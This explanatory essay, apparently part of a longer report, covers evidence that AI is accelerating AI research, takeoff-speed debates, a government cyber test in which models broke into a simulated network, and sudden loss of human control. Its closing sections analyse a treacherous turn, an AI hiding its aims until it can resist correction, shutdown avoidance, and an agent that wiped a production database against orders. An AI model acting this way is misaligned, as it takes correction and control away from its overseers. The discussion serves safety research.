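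In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which is a better explanation. The scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. The scores of Anthropic's models did not speed up this way until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would also explain why progress in the industry's best models has not doubled in pace twice, to four times the original.

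METR and nostalgebraist agree that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, but they disagree about what keeps the pace high now. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit, which is a good reason to favour its view. But nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data well, and outsiders can't see the evidence that might refute it. If nostalgebraist is right, progress should continue along the new line without getting steeper, until the gains from this kind of training run out.

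### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research

The companies publish more dramatic figures. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September 2026, it announced that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from zero in February, according to *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026). Anthropic added that Claude never worked without a person in the loop.

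OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's published chart, daily AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026. If that figure is based on the prices outside customers would pay, OpenAI's actual cost is probably much lower.

All of these numbers measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster the research goes. An agent can write more code than necessary, or write code for an experiment that was not worth running. A researcher who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

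Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, thinks the eightfold rise in code is nevertheless informative. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and of other work. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could do only twice as much of the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. Since Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much, the ratio of code to other work can't be fixed, unless much of the code is useless.

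Economists often use a looser model, the Cobb-Douglas model, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. In this model, if coding used to take half a researcher's time, writing eight times as much code multiplies their output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding took a third of their time, output doubles. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

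His conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree, and so did readers. One objection in the discussion of Kwa's article was that easier coding lets a team test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Those extra experiments are useful, but they were presumably the ones that seemed least promising, so they are probably worth less than the experiments people were already running.

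### Can researchers tell how much faster they are?

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain at the time of Mythos Preview. In October 2026, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system, and their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, shows how strong even the earlier claim was, taken literally. AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely. People may instead have been thinking of the tasks they now give to AI, many of which they would not have done without it.

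METR (2026) had already criticised such surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The best-known example is METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

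In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described newer data from developers using better tools, and the slowdown no longer appeared. Developers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which left the trial with the tasks on which they expected AI to help least.

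Fair trials are becoming harder to run because the people who benefit most from AI refuse to give it up, even for half of their tasks. The tools tested earlier are now out of date, but the results are still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Developers mistook a 19% slowdown for a 20% gain, so a poll answer of 12 should not count for much on its own.

### Longer tasks, but few good questions

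Testing the models avoids the problem of asking people. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, used to double about every seven months. After METR updated its estimates in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling roughly every three and a half months.

This trend doesn't show why models are improving faster. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster improvement to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep multiplying that training's share of spending on compute once the share is large. The trend also doesn't independently confirm METR's 1.9. A straight line on the capabilities index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so the two measures largely track the same improvement in test results.

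Models do worse when nobody tells them what to do. In Salvaggio's example, the experiment with unpublished papers, agents could handle the engineering but kept using approaches that were failing. METR similarly found that AI inside Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life" that it might do so soon.

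These results are compatible with a large speed-up. A research team with good ideas but too few engineers could gain a great deal from agents that have no good ideas. The speed-up would stop growing once engineering was no longer the team's main constraint. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is more informative than the experiment with unpublished papers because it concerns the people and models doing the work, but Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks from the published assessment.

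### Why twice the progress might take ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much harder in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Cotra first supposes that software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, at one unit each per year. If total progress doubles to four units a year and compute still contributes one, software must now contribute three, which is triple its earlier rate. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the total, its progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's figures are uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the speedup, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

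Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which the two matter equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The staff isn't growing any faster, so AI has to keep adding more labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10 times. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of working time per calendar day, which is more valuable than giving each of them a team of ten.

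Her figure is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but this doesn't confirm either number, because an emoji poll is weak evidence and her estimate depends on an assumed model. Her model in effect sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, to 1. With the same equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double the pace of software progress. So either compute is a weaker bottleneck than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI has sped up software progress by less than the 2.5 or 3 times that METR thinks it has.

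### What forecasters made of it

The result surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She thinks Anthropic has crossed its own formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had passed an early warning level.

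The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its detailed intelligence explosion scenario "AI 2027", changed its predictions the most publicly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

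They used several methods and mainly forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
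| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

All of the group's forecasters now expect this system in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

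The five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of them depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal figures or the opinions of Anthropic's staff. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The earliest date also comes from a model under which the present speed-up was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in that model but could not settle on an explanation. Still, one can doubt the exact dates and think that automation has come closer. Even Lifland and colleagues' straight-line extension, which assumes no further acceleration, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

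Full automation of AI research would not guarantee a capability explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, one of the economists who developed the model of linked research fields, now expects automation much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. For the second, he thinks the evidence rules out the most severe compute bottlenecks, but not milder ones that take effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

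The third link depends on what caused the speed-up. If AI did not supply much extra labour, the existing research effort must have produced more progress than expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning was easy to improve. Doubts about AI's contribution therefore weaken the case that AI is adding research labour, but strengthen the case that research effort is productive. However, an unusually productive new method may be a one-time gain, whereas AI that does more research with each generation could keep adding to the pace. Davidson still considers an explosion far from inevitable.

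## Would the change arrive as a jump or as continuous acceleration?

A process can be very fast and still pass through every intermediate stage. In the worked example of the growth equation, AI progress becomes more than ten times as fast in 17 months, yet the curve has no break. A jump, or discontinuity, skips the intermediate stages or passes through them too quickly for anyone to use them. The difference matters because if AI improves continuously, developers can test their safety methods on slightly weaker systems first, and governments get some warning, though perhaps not much.

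The usual vocabulary mixes up speed and continuity. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for AI's shift from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Others call any gradual takeoff slow, even if it takes only a few years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on Tom Davidson's work, describes such a takeoff, in which a feedback loop makes the last stages much faster than the first. In the essay's "fast" takeoff, a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

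### From Hanson to Christiano

In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over a long time and no single moment counted as the start. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in between a few hours and a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells the debate and its sequel, and describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

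Christiano expects gradual change that is still fairly dramatic, with AI improving AI and runaway growth. He argues that anyone who can build a powerful system could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that a slightly worse version of something very useful is still very useful. So before any AI is great at improving AI, a mediocre one will already have changed the world. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

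He also proposed a test for slow takeoff, which is met if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of 19% a year. AI Impacts checked for the same four-to-one pattern in estimates of past world output and found exceptions only between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, a period for which any estimate is rough.

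The test measures how sharply growth accelerates, not whether it is continuous. If the economy's doubling time fell from ten years to one year and then to five weeks, the world would fail the test even if the growth curve were smooth.

Christiano's test also measures the economy instead of AI. Yudkowsky objected that regulators might keep useful systems, such as self-driving cars, off the market until it no longer mattered, and that a capable enough AI might hide its abilities. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* adds that AI could be such a small part of the economy that its growth hardly shows in the total until it is about to dominate. These objections are stronger now than they were in 2018. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI may outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, and such systems could soon afterwards double world output in a year, there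 would be no time for a four-year doubling first. The test would then indicate a fast takeoff even if AI had passed through every level of ability.

Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement is about whether the abilities themselves arrive gradually. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by giving an earlier failed one four times the wingspan. He accepts that some precursor always exists, but doubts that it will be much use as a warning. For example, Fermi's reactor in Chicago came close to sustaining a chain reaction only about an hour before it did.

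### How often have technologies jumped?

Both sides can find examples, so counting the jumps is more useful. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800 five years later, it has made a century's progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. A "large" discontinuity is one of at least a hundred years, and a "robust" one departs from a trend clear enough that the jump could not be mistaken for noise.

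The researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, produced by 63 events. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that perhaps four would meet the stricter standard.

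Some of the jumps depend on the choice of measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts the telegraph cable of 1858 as a huge jump in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive force.

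Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-breaking ocean liners reached in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but they didn't count in the transatlantic speed record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919 at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement entered the record at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, which Grace thinks people could have predicted by watching the speed and range of rockets.

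Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity worth ten or more years of progress. This offers limited reassurance, because a jump worth three years could take a company from useful assistants to systems that run its research, yet would fall below the survey's threshold. The survey also suggests that jumps and accelerations often occur together. Of 15 trends whose pace changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change.

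### What happened between chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a jump is human evolution. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years, which mostly gave animals better memories or a few more instincts. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second, which took about seven million years, led to mathematics and spaceships. If AI's history since the 1950s corresponded to the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, those seven million years would correspond to about one year, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the comparison very forced.

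Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for engineering ability, so a simple change that would have made them far better at technology could go unused for a long time. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his further point that evolution acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group gains a lot. AI developers, however, want useful systems, so they would adopt a simple change that made their product ten times better as soon as they found it. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* attributes the difference to what is being selected for. Even if developers searched as blindly as evolution does, selecting for usefulness should make usefulness grow continuously.

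Yudkowsky answers that the example is still evidence about minds. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. A small change in design can therefore produce a very wide range of abilities, and AI developers might come across such a change too.

Christiano has the stronger argument, at least for abilities that developers are trying to improve. The human example shows that a jump is possible, but not that one is likely when thousands of researchers are looking for every small gain. But he also says that features nobody is optimising can change very quickly. A dangerous ability could grow as a by-product while developers measure and train for coding or customer service. For such abilities, AI development may be more like evolution than he would want.

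### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the best-known recent case for continuity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. Even if a new method arrives suddenly, businesses still have to learn what it's good for and reorganise their work around it. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

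They have since explained that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with the "AI 2027" forecasters, who hold nearly the opposite view. Both groups agreed that AI able to do practically everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

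Their account of adoption is convincing for hospitals and banks, but it doesn't settle what could happen inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. Hackers don't need to wait for approval either.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* uses a longer history to argue for continuity. Writing, the printing press and nuclear weapons all brought great changes, but societies eventually found ways to govern them. Under the paper's proposed forecastability test, progress remains normal as long as simple scaling models keep predicting how well AI systems perform. But average performance can stay on a predictable curve while a particular ability goes from useless to reliable within one generation of models.

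### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An improvement of nine percentage points per step takes the model from almost never finishing the task to usually finishing it.

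The table follows a model whose error rate halves every six months.

| Months | Errors per step | Success at a 5-step task | Success at a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 24 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 97% | 73% |

The error rate falls gradually, but anyone who tested the model only on the long task would see almost no progress for a year, then a rise in the success rate to more than 50% over the next year.

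Researchers argued about this effect in the early 2020s. In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

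Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets four digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they gave partial credit, arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of suddenly. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

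This explained many of the jumps, and Wei's team had already mentioned the possibility. But someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so the harsher measure often mattered more in practice. Partial credit is still useful because it can reveal progress before models start to succeed at the whole task.

### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

A striking recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11,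 and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

The models worked without human help, but in favourable conditions. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

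Tests with more gradations show a smaller change between the same two generations. The table gives scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are big gains for one generation of models, but Sol was already capable and Astra still has clear limits. Earlier results on easier networks also showed intermediate stages. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The first version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according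 to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Explaining a change from complete failure to complete success by small errors over many steps would require a much larger improvement than any in Irregular's scores. Suppose two models each make 12 attempts at the 50-step task. A model that fails 6% of steps has a better than even chance of failing all 12 attempts. To have a better than even chance of completing all 12, a model has to fail only about 0.1% of steps, which is a sixtyfold improvement.

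Persistence could account for the difference. An agent can often try again when a step goes wrong. If each try succeeds half the time and the agent gives up after four tries, it fails at about 6% of steps. If it notices its failures and keeps going for up to ten tries, it fails at only 0.1%. Its chance of success on each try hasn't changed, but it can now finish a long task that it used to fail almost every time. These numbers are only an illustration, but Astra does much better than Sol on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can recover from failures during an attack.

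Using a single network also exaggerates the contrast. Every attempt faces the same obstacles, so if one obstacle is just beyond a model's ability, the model will fail every time, while a slightly better model may get past it every time. Testing on a dozen networks of varying difficulty would probably have shown a more gradual rise.

The overall trend gives little warning of such a change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that Mythos seems a dramatic leap in hacking, but that outside estimates placed it on the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only Anthropic's own version of the index showed the jump.

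So the Zero Energy result is good evidence of fast progress but weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability. For network defenders, though, the outcome matters more than the shape of the curve. One model never got in, and its successors got in on every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. An organisation that had planned to act once models succeeded half the time would have acted too late, because no model in this test had that success rate.

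## How could human oversight fail suddenly?

Oversight fails suddenly at a "control cliff", a point where a small increase in AI systems' capability or autonomy causes a large, hard-to-reverse loss of human control over them. Researchers have no standard definition of this term, and even "loss of control" has several definitions.

### What it means to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss, in which the systems' own behaviour undermines control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path" to regaining control. *The 2026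 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the 2025 wording and covers both active and passive loss.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out that a literal reading would include a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing. They call this a "deviation", because people could easily contain it.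 They reserve "loss of control" for events that do at least about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment. Few of the 130 works they reviewed described such an event in any detail. They found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to put a cost on. Four ended in human extinction, and eight in disasters that people could eventually contain.

Most of these definitions require that control be hard to regain, so the definition of a cliff does too. None specifies how quickly control must be lost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) found scenarios in the literature ranging from instantaneous to years long. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early writers mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a capable enough system either crosses or doesn't, while later writers treat it as a matter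 of degree. The two groups often had different causes in mind, so both could be right.

### A steep fall and a fast one

Suppose overseers catch 90% of a model's serious errors, and this share falls by a tenth of its value with each new generation of models. After seven generations, they catch 43%. This takes seven years at one generation a year, or seven months at one a month. The decline is gradual in both cases because no single generation accounts for much of it, even though the seven-month decline looks sudden. In a sudden failure, the share would fall from 90% to 43% between one generation and the next.

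Whether oversight fails gradually or suddenly affects what a pause can achieve. If it declines gradually, people who notice trouble at 70% can stop there, improve their methods and then continue. They have no reason to stop before a sudden failure, because the last measurement is still 90%. A capability explosion would speed up a gradual decline, which is dangerous in itself, but oversight would still pass through the intermediate levels instead of dropping straight from 90%.

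To count as a cliff, the fall in oversight must also be hard to reverse. If developers can get back to where they were by withdrawing the new model and reinstalling the old one, the failure is serious but isn't a cliff. Most of the proposed causes explain either why the fall would be steep or why it would be hard to reverse, but not both.

The definition should include autonomy because people can cause oversight to fail without training a better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control: AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, they must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. If a model already meets the first two conditions, a small change in its permissions could be enough to meet the third.

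### Erosion, and how it might end

The best-known account of gradual loss of control is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks, and ordinary people's votes and spending lose much of their influence. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or leaping ahead of the others. Losses in one area also spread to others, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. They expect the result to be effectively irreversible.

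So gradual disempowerment meets the half of the definition of a cliff that concerns reversal. Stix and colleagues call this kind of loss a "creeping problem", because it may be difficult to say when control is lost, especially in advance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court whose judges no longer understand the evidence has less control over its verdicts, even if the software that prepared the evidence has no aims.

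*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing influence usually notice, argue about it and organise, and their resistance could slow the erosion or reverse it. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline. But people resist with votes, strikes and boycotts, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken, so resistance would work much better early than late. *Why do we need social singularity?* also expects social conflict to cause sudden shifts, so a decline that isn't smooth could still end badly.

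Erosion could also end in sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how many smaller harms, such as manipulation, mass surveillance and economic disruption, could weaken a society until some triggering event makes it collapse. This would be a control cliff if the trigger were a modest upgrade to AI systems that already run much of the society, but not if it were an ordinary shock such as a war or a banking crisis.

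Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability", which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. In this state, an AI system already has, or could get, all the access and ability it would need to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst could be misalignment, meaning that the system has goals its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Until a catalyst arrives, loss of control is "suspended", and people may not know that they are in danger or what is protecting them.

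Stix and colleagues argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to disaster, because every change to the system or its use brings another risk. If each change carried a 1% risk, a hundred changes would bring a 63% chance of at least one disaster. But if people learned enough from each change to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would stay below 2% however many changes they made. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems change, which Stix and colleagues don't establish. They do think that strong enough safeguards could, at least in theory, keep holding off disaster.

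The Institute for Security and Technology considers a gradual loss of control most likely. In a *Q&A* (2026) with its researchers, the institute borrows Hemingway's line about how people go bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Its warning scale follows the same pattern. At level 3, several AI products show the same worrying behaviour, but people can still correct course. At level 4, which involves active concealment and real harm, people may start to lose that ability. The institute's evidence for a gradual loss is that warning signs appeared first in laboratories and later in some products. This shows that misbehaviour can spread in stages, but not that control would be lost the same way.

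### An AI that cooperates until it could win

The classic argument that oversight could fail suddenly is the "treacherous turn", which Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines decades in which machines become safer as they get smarter. Driverless cars, for example, have fewer accidents as their software improves, and people conclude that intelligence makes AI safe. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sealed environment. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

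The researchers mistakenly treat good behaviour as evidence of good aims. An AI that shares its developers' aims will cooperate, but so will a weak AI with different aims, if it can work out that open opposition would fail. As an AI with different aims becomes more intelligent, it gets better at cooperating, until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

A smooth rise in ability could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of successfully resisting correction rises a little with each upgrade. If it would gain a great deal by succeeding and lose everything by failing, it should cooperate until the chance passes some threshold, then defect. The chance itself might also rise steeply, as the chance of completing a 50-step task does when each step becomes more reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would probably need several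 abilities in combination, such as long-term planning and deception. If it needed five independent abilities, and each went from working half the time to working 90% of the time, the combination would go from working 3% of the time to 59%.

How much warning people get depends on how patient the AI is. An AI that would act on a 10% chance of success would fail nine times out of ten, and its developers would learn a lot from the failures. If it waited for a 95% chance, they would have almost no failures to learn from. The AI would also have to judge its chances accurately and hide its aims from developers who study its internal workings as well as its behaviour. If many different models were in use, the impatient or overconfident ones would probably reveal their aims first. So hidden aims alone are not enough for a treacherous turn, although the other requirements become easier to meet as AI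 becomes more capable.

In Bostrom's second version, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for years the only way to do so is to be helpful and pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It had no plan to hide before then, so even a perfect inspection of its intentions would have found nothing wrong. The example is dated in one respect, because today's language models can easily explain why a sponsor would object to the electrodes, but an AI can know what people want without having it as a goal.

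In the strategic version, oversight fails both suddenly and irreversibly because the AI waits to act until it can win, which means waiting until people can't undo what it does.

### Abilities that spread further than values

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a different route, the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far beyond the tasks it was trained on, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its developers trained will not carry over. This could happen even if the AI had not been pretending earlier, because its values were shallower than they seemed.

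His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave many descendants. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They still had the desires, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

Soares also attributes the asymmetry to the fact that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, because false beliefs cause failures everywhere. Nothing comparable pushes an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want, since accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. Better thinking may even undermine the training, because an AI can't achieve most goals once it has been shut down, so a more capable system has more reason to avoid shutdown. Soares stresses that none of this requires recursive self-improvement, since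 humans overtook chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

Critics have mostly attacked the analogy with human evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes humanity's sudden rise to culture. A person learns far more in a lifetime than genes can pass on, and for most of evolution nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Once people could teach one another, their learning accumulated much faster than evolution could respond. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because developers directly adjust the weights that hold what the model has learned.

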